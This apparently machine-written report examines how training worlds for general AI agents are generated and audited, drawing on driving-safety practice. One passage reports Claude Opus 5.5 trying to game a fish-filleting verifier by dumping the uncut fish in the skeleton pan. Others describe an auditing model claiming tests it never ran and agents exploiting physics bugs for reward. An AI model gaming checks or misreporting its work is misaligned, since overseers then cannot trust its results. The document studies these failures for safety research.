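WP.29 can revise the rules as such evidence comes in. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the plan for the next phase includes at least two rounds of amendments to R185 and GTR 26, with the final drafts due by January 2029. Japan has proposed examining systems in which a single AI model does all the driving, because it is hard to see how such a model reaches its decisions or to find the cause of an accident. Coverage of such a system would depend even more on what the car does in tests, since an assessor could not examine perception and planning separately.

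## What worlds are general agents trained on, and how are those worlds checked?

Developers train general agents in interactive video, in simulated software, and in programs or 3D scenes built by coding agents (AI models that write and run code). They check these worlds mostly with software and other AI models, because there are too many for people to inspect. The checks test existing worlds for defects, so they do not show which kinds of world are missing.

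### Interactive video

A designer creates a world in Genie 3, the Google DeepMind model that Waymo adapted for its simulations, by supplying only a text description or a starting image. The model generates the scene frame by frame as the agent moves through it. According to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, a world lasts several minutes, and the model keeps up to a minute of what it has shown in memory. If the agent returns to a room after a longer absence, the furniture may have changed. The number of possible worlds has no fixed limit. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced that some of Google's paying subscribers in the United States could create them too.

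In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team trained an agent, also called SIMA 2, in worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent is a version of Google's Gemini model that takes images of the screen as input and controls a keyboard and mouse. It had already learned to act in video games, mostly from recordings of people playing. In the Genie worlds, it practised without human examples. One Gemini model set the tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The team then trained SIMA 2 on its own scored attempts.

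The training worlds were urban, and the test worlds were natural. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a candy store. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom.

The improvement in natural scenes suggests that the agent learned something general about navigation. But Genie 3 made both sets of worlds and Gemini scored both, so some of the gain could come from habits that suit Genie's scenes or Gemini's scoring. The SIMA Team had adjusted the scoring instructions to match people's preferences between recorded attempts, but only on a small set.

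### Simulated software

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team presents a model that simulates terminals, search engines, phone apps and four other kinds of software. When an agent types a command, the model predicts the text a real computer would return, without running the command. It learned this from more than ten million recorded interactions with real software.

The designer's prompt can specify what to simulate, which actions the agent may take, the initial state, example exchanges and special instructions. In one example, the simulated computer has only 2 GB of free disk space, and installing a large package must fail after the download. The model fills in the progress bar, the error message and the leftover files.

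The Qwen Team used the model to simulate OpenClaw, a platform for agents that handle email, schedules and files. The model had not been trained on any OpenClaw environments. The team created about 4,000 environments from a small pool of real sessions by varying the files and accounts and rewording or combining the tasks. An agent was then trained in them by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well.

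| Benchmark | Before training | Trained with a general-purpose model as simulator | Trained with Qwen-AgentWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-Eval | 65.4 | 66.7 | 69.7 |
| QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 47.8 | 55.0 |

The gains of 4.3 and 7.1 points depended on a simulator trained for the job, since the agent hardly improved with a general-purpose one. The larger gain was on the Qwen Team's own benchmark. The experiment didn't compare training in simulated environments with training in real ones.

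A second experiment did make that comparison, using invented worlds to train search agents. The team created 1,000 worlds, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows of made-up facts, such as a smartphone market ranking for 2029 with real brands and non-existent models. Qwen-AgentWorld simulated the search engine. Because the facts were invented, the agent had to search rather than answer from memory. It was also less likely to learn false claims about the real world.

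On WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents fill in tables with information from the real web, the agent's F1 score rose from 34.0 to 50.3 after training in the invented worlds. An agent trained for the same number of steps with a live search engine reached 45.6. A much larger agent that started at 70.1 gained only 3.9 points from the invented worlds.

The agents' habits help explain the result. The designers had told the simulator to return search snippets that hinted at the answer without giving it, so the agent learned to open 4.0 pages per task instead of 2.5. The agent with the live search engine often found enough in the snippets and cut its page openings to 1.5. The simulator's search results matched real ones poorly, scoring 37.8 out of 100 in the Qwen Team's own comparison. A car simulator this unrealistic would be faulty because testers use it to predict what happens on the road,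 but a training world can still be useful if it makes the agent practise a skill it needs.

The simulator needs a detailed initial state. If the prompt doesn't say what a database contains, the model has to invent the contents, and its answers may not fit the task. The Qwen Team reports that the simulation is then less accurate and training on it helps less.

Instructions about how the simulator should respond also matter. Without them, practice in the simulator raised an agent's score on MCPMark, a benchmark of multi-step work with real software tools, from 21.5 to 24.6, and lowered its score on Tool Decathlon, a similar benchmark, from 32.4 to 31.5. With instructions that specified which errors to inject and what the final state should be, the scores rose to 33.8 on MCPMark and 36.1 on Tool Decathlon.

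### Programs and 3D scenes

A coding agent can instead write the world as ordinary software, which then runs without the model. This world is easier to check because an auditor can read the code and repeat a run exactly.

*Agent-World* (2026), by researchers at Renmin University of China and ByteDance, describes 1,978 such environments with 19,822 tools. The designers take themes from real tool servers, tool documentation and companies' product requirements. For each theme, one agent collects data from the web into a database, and another writes tools for using it.

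Some tasks are built backwards from their answers. Software picks a chain of tools, usually with each tool's output feeding the next, and runs it to get an answer. A language model then writes a question with that answer, so each of these tasks has at least one known solution. Agents trained in these environments outperformed the comparison models across 23 benchmarks, and scores rose with the number of environments.

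Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, used US data on jobs and daily activities to break the physical work robots might need to do into small actions, such as threading a bolt, and weighted each action by its economic value. From these they selected 120 groups of actions, one for each planned simulation. Coding agents have built 25 of the simulations, with 200 tasks in total. The agents research how people do the work, then write the scene, the physics and the tasks.

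One of the 25 simulations is about opening a gift box. An AI model with access to the exact position of every object wrote programs that solved two tasks in it. Aggarwal and Welleck used 1,000 successful runs of these programs to train π0.5, a small robot-control model that sees only camera images and the robot's joint positions. Its success rate on the two tasks rose from 0% to 53%, and was 55% with object positions, appearances and physics not used in training. All the tests were in simulation, so they don't show whether π0.5 could open a real box.

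### What people look at

In all four systems, people mainly check something other than the individual worlds.

| System | Worlds or tasks | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| *SIMA 2* | Urban and natural scenes from Genie 3 | Compared a small set of recorded attempts |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | About 4,000 OpenClaw environments and 1,000 invented search worlds | Approved the prompt templates used to train the simulator |
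| *Agent-World* | 1,978 environments | Sorted category labels |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | 25 simulations with 200 tasks | Wrote the criteria and checklists for the auditing agents |

Whether a particular world is sound therefore depends on automatic checks.

### Does the world run?

The most basic check is whether the software works. *Agent-World* keeps a tool if it compiles and passes more than half of its tests. This is a low threshold, since a tool that fails four tests out of ten is kept. The same agent writes the tool and its tests, so one misunderstanding can affect both.

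Aggarwal and Welleck's checks are stricter. In each of three rounds, four auditing agents read the simulation's code, rerun its experiments and report problems to the agent that built it. In a welding simulation, the auditors found that the physics engine had moved a loose bracket but the heat model's copy had stayed in the old place, so the robot was welding a bracket that was no longer there.

One of the four auditors tried to break each simulation using only actions the robot is allowed to take, and found a real defect in about three quarters of them. In a football simulation, for example, pushing the ball into the turf launched it at high speed. Reinforcement learning could teach an agent to score by exploiting such defects. The builder repaired them and confirmed each repair by replaying the auditor's actions. But the builder and the auditors were all the same model, Claude Opus 5.5,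 so they may well have overlooked the same errors.

### Can the agent do the task?

A world can run without errors and still contain an impossible task. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that eight of 144 generated tasks checked (5.6%) were invalid. Some of these had ambiguous or incomplete descriptions, and some required functions that the software didn't have.

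Aggarwal and Welleck require proof only that each separate step of a task is physically possible. In one task, a humanoid robot has to copy a drawing of the Golden Gate Bridge onto a whiteboard. As proof, the simulator applied artificial forces that pulled the caps off the markers and pressed the markers along all 34 strokes. No robot had to complete the drawing, because the designers wanted tasks beyond the ability of current models.

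Three leading models failed all 25 of the hardest tasks, which were held back for testing. These failures are hard to interpret because the tasks may just be difficult, but a few could be impossible if their steps don't work in sequence.

### Does success mean what the designer intended?

The program that decides whether an agent has succeeded, called a verifier, can also be wrong. Aggarwal and Welleck's auditors found that a robot in a barcode-scanning task scored higher for doing nothing than for scanning part of the shelf. The football verifier counted some goals close to a post as misses.

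Agents also look for loopholes. In a fish-filleting task, Claude Opus 5.5 was supposed to put the skeleton in a separate pan from the fillets. It put the whole uncut fish in the skeleton pan, expecting the verifier to check only for the skeleton. It got no reward because the verifier also measured how much fillet meat was in that pan.

A verifier can do this only if the world keeps a record of its objects. Genie 3 produces images, so SIMA 2 needs another model to judge its success from video. Such judges are often wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 13 models that judged whether robots had completed a task. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance.

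A judge can also look more accurate than it is. In *Autonomous Continual Learning*, an automatic judge agreed with the reference labels on 89.4% of attempts by OpenAI's o3 model, but only 42.1% of the attempts it passed were real successes. Most attempts failed, so the judge could agree with most labels by correctly rejecting failures. Training on the attempts it passed would reinforce more failures than successes.

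### Automatic auditors for 3D worlds

*WorldAuditBench* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models find defects by exploring a world. Its 213 tasks, set in 13 existing 3D environments, each contain one anomaly that the researchers planted by hand. Some anomalies, such as a floating chair, are visible at once, but others appear only if the auditor acts, for example by walking into a fence that should be solid or looking away from an object that then changes.

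The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found 42.3% of the anomalies within its limit of 40 actions and cost about $3 per task. People found 83.4% in up to ten minutes per task. The gap was widest for unexpected changes over time, where the model found 12.5% and people found 78.1%. These changes are probably harder to find because the auditor has to remember what it saw earlier.

In November 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds*, looked for a cheaper auditor. They split the chance of finding an anomaly into three factors:

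P(found) = P(in view) × P(triggered | in view) × P(recognised | triggered)

They trained a small model on 2,599 successful audits by a larger one, Gemini 4 Argon, and then tested both on *WorldAuditBench*.

| | Small model | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies brought into view | 72.3% | 88.7% |
| Anomalies triggered | 65.7% | 85.0% |
| Share of triggered anomalies recognised | 19.0% | 61.3% |
| Tasks solved | 15.7% | 54.9% |

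The small model had learned where to go and what to try, but it usually failed to detect the result. Yang and colleagues therefore had six copies explore each world and had the teacher review the recordings. This combination solved 55.9% of the tasks for about 70 cents each, compared with $3.23 when the teacher explored alone.

An auditor's account of what it tested is not reliable either. When Yang and colleagues prepared the training data, they checked the teacher's audits against the game engine's records, and in one group of worlds only 31% of the audits passed. In some audits, the teacher reported walking through an object that it had only walked past.

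Even the improved auditor would miss many defects. Suppose 300 of 1,000 generated worlds contain one defect each, and the auditor finds 56% of these defects without raising any false alarms. After the 168 flagged worlds are removed, 132 of the remaining 832 (16%) are still defective. Real audits could go worse, because the benchmark gives auditors a hint about the type of anomaly. The benchmark also doesn't penalise false alarms, since it counts a task as solved if any reported finding is right. And the planted anomalies may differ from the mistakes that world generators make.

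### Which worlds are missing?

An auditor that checked every world's correctness perfectly could still approve a million worlds that were all offices. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that methods for checking correctness are well established, but that evaluating diversity, complexity and fidelity needs more research.

The number of worlds is a poor measure of diversity. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, propose that two worlds E and E′ differ only as far as an agent could tell them apart:

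d(E, E′) = sup_π D( P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′) )

Here z is the record of what the agent sees, does and receives as feedback over a fixed number of steps, and D measures the difference between two probability distributions. Taking the supremum (sup) over behaviours π makes d the largest difference that any behaviour can reveal. If d is zero, the two worlds are the same for the agent, however different their code. By this definition, a new task in the same world doesn't count as a new world, so Aggarwal and Welleck have 25 worlds, whatever the number of tasks. The 4,000 OpenClaw environments may also contain far fewer distinct worlds, since they all come from a small pool of real sessions.

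Sorting the worlds into categories doesn't reveal missing kinds of work if the categories come from the worlds themselves. Software and three annotators derived *Agent-World*'s 20 main categories by grouping the project's own themes, so a kind of work absent from those themes has no category.

Aggarwal and Welleck can at least name some gaps, because they listed 120 simulations before building any. They have built 25 of them (21%). The list describes work that people do now, so it may omit situations that arise only when a robot does the work, much as recordings of human drivers missed the risks specific to automated cars.

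## Can the intended domain of a general agent be written down?

A company that gives an agent one job, such as processing invoices, can write down much of the agent's intended domain. Writing down the whole domain of a general agent is much harder, because its users keep finding new uses for it. Unless that domain is written down, an auditor can't calculate what fraction of it the agent's training worlds cover.

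### Extending the ODD to other AI systems

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposed that every AI system should have an operational design domain (ODD), as self-driving cars do. A copy appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2026, but Trail of Bits, a security company, published the proposal in March 2023, so its examples are models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, not agents that operate computers.

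Khlaaf criticizes most audits for examining a system's general properties without considering its operating envelope, the conditions in which it is meant to work. A model that anyone can use for anything has too many applications, and so too many risks, to assess. Aviation authorities approve a particular design against particular requirements, rather than certifying a generic vehicle for all purposes. Khlaaf similarly wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model.

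The proposed taxonomy has five categories.

| Category | What the assessor states | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use | Health, law, transport |
| Users and agents | The people involved and their roles | End users, data labellers, people who correct the model |
| Vector | The part of the system where a hazard arises | Training data, source code, user interface |
| Protected characteristics | The groups that could suffer harm | Age, disability, race |
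| Assets | What the organisation has to protect | Data, money, computing power |

Assessors work through the categories and record each hazard in a table with a field for every category. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the training data for a skin-cancer classifier leave out part of the population, and someone uses the classifier on non-white skin. The domain is health, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. Assessors then rate the severity and likelihood of each hazard, and developers add safeguards until the risk is acceptable.

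This is a reasonable way to look for hazards, but it doesn't yet set testable limits as a car's ODD does. The Norhaven robotaxi may drive in rainfall up to 7.6 mm/h, so a tester can determine whether a test is within that limit. A tester can't determine from Khlaaf's category "health" whether a particular medical question is inside the domain. The list is also long enough that choosing one domain, one human role, one protected characteristic and one asset already gives more than 30,000 combinations. Khlaaf encourages organisations to add finer categories of their own, and they would need to do so before anyone could calculate coverage.

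### How aviation ties the domain to the data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has more detailed guidance for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. It distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the ODD of the component that contains the machine-learning model. For a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, the operational domain might include altitude, weather and time of day. The component's ODD repeats the relevant limits and adds conditions that affect the model, such as image contrast and blur from vibration.

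The component's limits can be narrower than the system's if the model works only in better weather. They are occasionally wider, because training on a wider range can improve the model's performance. Experts in both the aircraft system and the component have to review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other. The developer then collects data to match the ODD.

EASA asks for evidence that the data are complete and representative. A developer can check completeness by dividing the ODD into boxes, much like the bins used for scenario coverage, and counting the data points in each. The developer checks representativeness by using statistical tests to compare the data with the conditions expected in service.

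Covering rare conditions can conflict with keeping a sample representative. If fog with a low sun occurs in one landing out of 5,000, a representative sample of 10,000 landings will contain about two examples, far too few to train or test a model. Adding more examples improves coverage of that condition but makes the sample less representative. A developer can add synthetic data to fill gaps, but EASA says test data should ideally come from the real world, with synthetic data as a supplement.

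According to the guidance, counting boxes has limits, because assessing completeness usually takes extensive expert judgement and nobody can list every background that might appear in an image. One suggested remedy is a program that estimates how likely a set of data is to come from the intended domain. Developers can test the program on data known to be inside or outside the domain, without describing every background. For an office agent, the equivalent of the background is the content of every document and web page it may open, which is probably even harder to list.

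EASA's approach depends on restrictions that a general agent would not meet. Each component must have a defined function and must not keep learning in service, and EASA will not at first accept machine learning in the most safety-critical roles. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. It plans a second for 2026, which would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025).

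### What carmakers have to show about their data

For road vehicles, the corresponding document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which ISO published in December 2024. It covers safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced vehicles. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers meet its data requirements by linking each safety requirement, and each part of the ODD, to specific requirements for the data. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the links must work in both directions, so a reviewer can also trace a data requirement back to the safety requirement behind it.

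A data set is incomplete if it has no night scenes but the car may drive at night, or if it has few obstacles at close range. Developers look for such gaps with established hazard-analysis methods. One method is to apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the data and consider what would follow. An obvious result is "no pedestrians at night", which developers can identify before collecting any images.

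The data sets must also be independent of each other. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example that violates this requirement, in which consecutive frames of one video are split between training and test data. The frames are nearly identical, so the test is too easy. Taking all the data from the same streets is another violation. Google DeepMind's test of SIMA 2 does not meet the requirement, because one generator made both the training and the test worlds.

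Like scenario coverage, these checks cannot reveal a condition that is missing from the ODD itself.

### Deriving the domain from records

When experts can't write the domain down, developers may be able to infer it from records of use. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, present a method for doing this at the German Aerospace Center. Each recorded situation becomes a point xᵢ, with one coordinate for each measured condition, such as speed or altitude. The method then calculates how close a new situation x is to each recorded one:

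αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The result is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ determines how fast it falls, and the method sets it from the spacing between neighbouring records. A second formula combines the values:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two recorded situations give 0.6 and 0.5 and all others give 0, the combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The new situation counts as inside the domain if this value reaches a threshold. Developers use held-out records to set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar situations. They can also supply situations known to be outside the domain, and the method shrinks the influence of nearby records until it excludes those situations.

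The researchers tested the method on two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain they already knew. The vertical version tells pilots to climb or descend, and the horizontal version tells them to turn. They used 622,110 recorded situations for the vertical version and 385,925 for the horizontal one, then checked a million new situations for each. The threshold in the table allows the method to wrongly exclude 10% of situations like the recorded ones.

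| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted situations that were truly inside the domain | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| The same share if the method had accepted everything | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Share of the true domain's test situations that the method accepted | 59.2% | 46.1% |

The method therefore rarely accepted a situation it should have rejected, but it missed about half of the true domain. The 10% limit did not protect against this because it applies only to situations like those on record, and the aircraft records did not cover large parts of the domain.

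The method is much better than drawing the smallest convex shape around the data, which also encloses any holes. In a region that the researchers had excluded from the vertical domain, the convex shape wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points and the new method 4.2%. The new method's error rate fell to 0.55% after the researchers gave it examples of excluded points from that region.

Christensen and colleagues stress that the result shows where data are dense, not where the system is safe. A dangerous situation that appears often in the records is therefore included in the domain. For an agent, the records would be logs of what people have asked it to do, so the derived domain would include common misuse and omit tasks that nobody has requested yet. Someone would also have to represent tasks as numbers that place similar tasks close together, which is much harder than recording altitude.

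An auditor would also need records from real use, which a new agent doesn't have. Like *Agent-World*'s categories, a domain derived from the training worlds could not show what those worlds lack.

### Why a general agent resists a list

People value a general agent because it can do tasks that nobody listed. A robotaxi company chooses the streets where its cars drive, but an agent's users choose its software, files and goals. Limiting the agent to a fixed list of tasks would remove much of its value, but letting it accept any task would make its domain as hard to test as the unlimited ODD of a level 5 car.

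A taxonomy of software would also go out of date with every new program, and people would disagree about what counts as acceptable in a taxonomy of social situations. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She et al., 2026) describes a benchmark for customer-management agents that contains two nearly identical questions about whether a sales lead is qualified. The agent is supposed to answer one and refuse the other on privacy grounds, and the researchers could not write a single rule that fitted both.

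In a review of 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents, none of the 55 for general-purpose agents had rules for the agent as a whole that someone could check against its actions. Five of the 25 for agents with a specific job did. This supports the view that a narrow job makes rules easier to write, but it doesn't prove that general rules are impossible. Most of the benchmarks for specific jobs also lacked checkable rules, although the researchers think their designers could have written them.

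*Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) proposes classifying all domains and tasks in a hierarchy, perhaps built on existing classifications of industries. A developer who claims that an agent is general would have to state which part of the hierarchy the evidence covers, for example "household, object manipulation, indoor". This would make claims easier to compare and stop developers from presenting success at household tasks as general ability. But, like Aggarwal and Welleck's list of physical work, a hierarchy based on existing industries could miss tasks that arise only because machines do the work.

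### Stating the domain in smaller pieces

A more promising reply to the objection is to describe each use of the agent instead of the agent itself. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) proposes giving each deployment a job description that states what the agent should know, which systems it can act on, and how its actions are verified and approved. The same model can then have one domain in an accounts office and another in a hospital.

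A developer can also state the domain by tool or permission. *OS Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that operate computers and phones, describes them by their environment, the information they can access and the actions they can take. An administrator can limit all three, even if nobody can list the tasks. This works well for a tool that only looks up flights, but achieves little if the agent may run any command or open any website, because either permission allows a very wide range of actions.

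Software can enforce many such limits. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for an airline's customer-service agent, a car's voice assistant and an agent that handles medical records. They judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of them (74%), usually with a simple check before the agent uses a tool. For example, the booking system can refuse to cancel a flight that has already departed. When the requirements were only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. The code checks prevented these violations without reducing the share of tasks completed.

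The 74% is a rough guide, since a language model wrote the medical rules. A person or another AI model had to judge the other requirements, which concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense.

The third option is to start from a hazard, such as paying a fraudster, and list the actions and circumstances that could lead to it. The list can be short even when the tasks are open-ended, because only a few actions move money. But this approach covers only hazards that someone has thought of.

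### A trial specification

Here is a short specification for an invented agent that processes invoices in the accounts office of Norhaven's port.

| Line | How to check it |
|---|---|
| 1. Use only the email program, the spreadsheet program and the invoice system. | Automatically |
| 2. Open only the folders for this year's invoices. | Automatically |
| 3. Accept tasks only from the accounts of the five office staff. | Automatically |
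| 4. Prepare payments of up to €5,000, and make none until a member of staff confirms it. | Automatically |
| 5. Draft emails to suppliers, but do not send them. | Automatically |
| 6. Do only routine bookkeeping. | By judgement |
| 7. Treat text in invoices and emails as information, not as instructions. | By judgement |
| 8. Stop and ask if an invoice looks unusual. | By judgement |
| 9. State nothing that the records do not support. | By judgement |
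| 10. Work only for staff with honest intentions. | Not checkable: the computer has no record of intentions |
| 11. Rely on staff to read each payment carefully before confirming it. | Not checkable: the system records only the click |
| 12. Handle every kind of invoice that suppliers will send next year. | Not checkable: nobody can list them yet |

Suppose a regular supplier appears to send a €4,200 invoice with a new bank account number, and an employee asks the agent to prepare the payment. The request satisfies all five lines that software can check. Whether the agent should stop depends on line 8, and people may disagree about what looks unusual. If the email came from a fraudster, the last protection is the person who confirms the payment, and line 11 assumes that this person is paying attention.

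The office can close this gap by adding the line "Stop if the bank account differs from the one on file." Software can check that, and testers can look for the same situation in the training worlds. However, the agent will also stop for every supplier who really has changed banks.

The automatic lines are good for limiting what the agent does but poor for measuring coverage. They list programs, folders and amounts, but the job is difficult mostly because of what the invoices contain. Training worlds could include every permitted program and payment size without including a single changed bank account. A useful denominator for coverage would also need lines such as the new one, which someone has to think of.

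The developer of a general agent doesn't know every office that will use it, but could collect specifications like this from, say, 100 customers, build a list of training situations from 80 of the specifications, and compare it with the other 20. If the list already covers nearly everything in those 20, it is probably good enough for similar customers. If each new specification adds many situations, the objection to a fixed list is right, and a coverage figure based on the list would soon be out of date.

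## Which driving practices carry over to auditing training worlds?

Most of the driving practices carry over, but nearly all need changes because an agent learns from a training world, whereas driving tests evaluate a finished system. An auditor therefore has to know whether each situation occurred, how often the agent met it, and which behaviour earned a reward there.

### Why one visit is not enough

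Many software faults appear whenever a particular combination of inputs occurs, so a single test can reveal them. But a model learns through repetition. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), from Virginia Tech and the US standards institute NIST, point out that a combination that occurs once in the training data may not affect the model, although simple coverage would count it.

In reinforcement learning, a model can attempt a task many times and learn nothing from it. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company General Reasoning trained a language model to work as a team of agents in 147 environments. For most environments, the model makes 16 attempts at a task, and training strengthens what the better attempts did. If all 16 get the same score, no attempt is better than the others, so the method drops the group.

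Suppose a task has only two scores, pass and fail, and the agent passes with probability p. The chance that a group of 16 attempts contains both results is

P(informative) = 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

This is almost 100% when the agent passes half the time, 15% when it passes 1% or 99% of the time, and 1.6% when it passes 0.1% of the time. A bin full of tasks that are much too hard or much too easy therefore adds little to training, however often the agent visits it.

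The auditor also has to count the tasks the agent trained on, not all the tasks available. The *Avalon-M1* environments contained 2.2 million tasks, but training used only 30,509 of them (1.4%).

Broken worlds matter more in training than in testing, because an agent that trained on one has already learned from it. When a tester finds that a simulated truck appeared out of nowhere, they can discard the run, and the car is unaffected.

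### The verdicts

In the last column, "tested" means that experiments support at least part of the verdict, and "inference" means that it rests on argument alone.

| Practice | What it relies on in driving | What exists for generated worlds | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered description | Agreed layers, from the road to digital information | A different scheme for each kind of world | Carries over with changes | Inference |
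| Functional, logical and concrete scenarios | A simulator that can run the same fixed values again | Exact replay for worlds written as code, but often not for learned ones | Carries over with changes | Inference |
| Coverage bins | A list of situations and recorded traffic to check it | Lists of tasks or abilities, and logs of training | Carries over with changes | Tested in part |
| Triggering-condition analysis | Experts who know how the car can fail | Search tools, but few methods that include rewards | Carries over with changes | Tested in part |
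| Generator qualification | Physical tests for comparison | Real software or robots for some worlds, nothing for invented ones | Carries over with changes | Tested in part |
| Safety case | Accident rates and a careful driver as benchmarks | Benchmarks for single hazards at most | Carries over with changes | Inference |
| Outside assessment | Approval authorities and common rules | No comparable rules for training worlds | Does not carry over yet | Inference |
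| In-service feedback | Incident reports and fleet monitoring | Full logs of training, and possibly logs of use | Carries over | Tested for training, inference for use |

### Describing a world that has rewards

*MANIGUARD* (2026) is a set of 200 tasks for household robots, such as taking an object from a crowded table without toppling anything. It varies one aspect at a time, much as testers do with the PEGASUS layers. For example, it moves the same tabletop to different rooms, so if the robot does worse, the room must be the cause. *MANIGUARD* uses this method for testing, but an auditor could describe training worlds in the same way.

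Training worlds need some layers that roads lack. In their position paper on scalable environments, Zhang and colleagues define an environment as

E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y)

Here S is the set of possible states, A the actions available to the agent, T the rules by which states change, O the possible observations, Ω the way a state produces an observation, and Y the feedback, including rewards. The PEGASUS layers mostly describe S. An audit also needs to describe A and Y, because an agent learns different things in two identical kitchens if one rewards speed and the other deducts points for broken glasses.

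The three levels of scenario need a similar change. "The robot carries a hot drink past a child" is a functional scenario, and adding ranges for the child's distance and the light level makes it a logical scenario. If the world is a program, fixed values and a fixed random seed make a concrete scenario that anyone can rerun. A learned generator may produce different worlds from the same prompt, and what happens next depends on the agent. The auditor therefore has to keep recordings of all the episodes or a sample of them, along with the prompt, the seed and the versions of the generator and the agent. *WM-Cov* calls for a similar record in driving tests.

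The agent's version matters because the agent changes during training. Suppose a robot finds early on that cupboards are difficult and stops opening them. The bin for cupboards then gets no new cases, even though the prompts have not changed. The mix of worlds may change too. The *Avalon-M1* sampler selects environments more often when their scores are changing quickly, so the model's practice in week one can differ greatly from its practice in week four. Driving has a mild version of this problem, since other cars cut in more often when a highway chauffeur leaves larger gaps. In training, the remedy is to count the situations that occurred in each stage separately.

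### Choosing the bins

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that coverage can guide training. They collected 200 visual environments and had GPT-5 break recorded attempts into abilities, such as identifying a target's position. This gave 72 core abilities. Their method then chose environments until they covered every ability, while avoiding environments that resembled those already chosen or whose training updates pulled the model in opposite directions.

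Two small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, were trained with the same amount of compute in each run. The table shows their relative improvement on environments that were not in any of the training sets.

| Training set | Environments | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 200 | 7.5% | 15.9% |
| Spread evenly over categories made by people | 30 | 2.2% | 6.2% |
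| Chosen by ability | 30 | 40.3% | 47.1% |
| Chosen by ability, ignoring conflicts | 34 | 2.8% | Not tested |

Zhu and colleagues also report larger average gains: 95.6% for their method, 43.4% for all 200 environments and 44.6% for the even spread. Those averages include scores on the training environments, which differ between methods, so the held-out results are a fairer comparison.

The result supports using bins, but the choice of bins made most of the difference. Spreading the environments evenly over sensible-looking categories did worse than using all of them. Coverage was not enough either. The set in the last row presumably covered all 72 abilities, since the procedure stops only once it has, but it did hardly better than the even spread. The experiment used small models and one pool of visual tasks, so other agents may behave differently.

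Filling the bins evenly is not a reliable goal. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody and Lanus, 2022) showed with handwritten digits that covering combinations of features can produce training sets that make models robust. But in the later pilot study by Lanus and colleagues, an uneven mix sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding data did not always correct the effect.

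A developer can instead measure which bins are worth filling, since the expected benefit of more data is a better reason to add worlds than an empty bin. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) estimates curves for how a robot's performance rises as it gets more data with varied lighting, camera positions or table heights. It extrapolates each curve to predict the benefit of further data, then uses the data-collection budget where the predicted benefit is greatest.

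### Without a traffic record

Recorded traffic shows how often cut-ins happen, but nobody has comparable data on how often a robot will carry a hot drink past a child, or on what users will ask a general agent to do.

The lack of such a record affects any overall score. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with an image classifier that is right for 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% if a tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if a tester uses 100 cats and 900 dogs. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers did their job properly, but neither could have given that figure without knowing the ratio of cats to dogs.

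Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the operational design domain, including how temperature depends on season. Where the probabilities are unknown, an auditor can still report the success rate in each bin. A family with a toddler and no pets can then give more weight to the bins that affect them.

Training worlds don't have to match real frequencies, and often they shouldn't, because an agent may need thousands of attempts at a situation it will meet once a year. The lack of a record of real frequencies is a much bigger obstacle to estimating risk. The SOTIF calculation that turns an acceptable injury rate into test hours doesn't carry over, because it needs representative driving and a set of training worlds is not a representative sample.

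### Hazards that roads don't have

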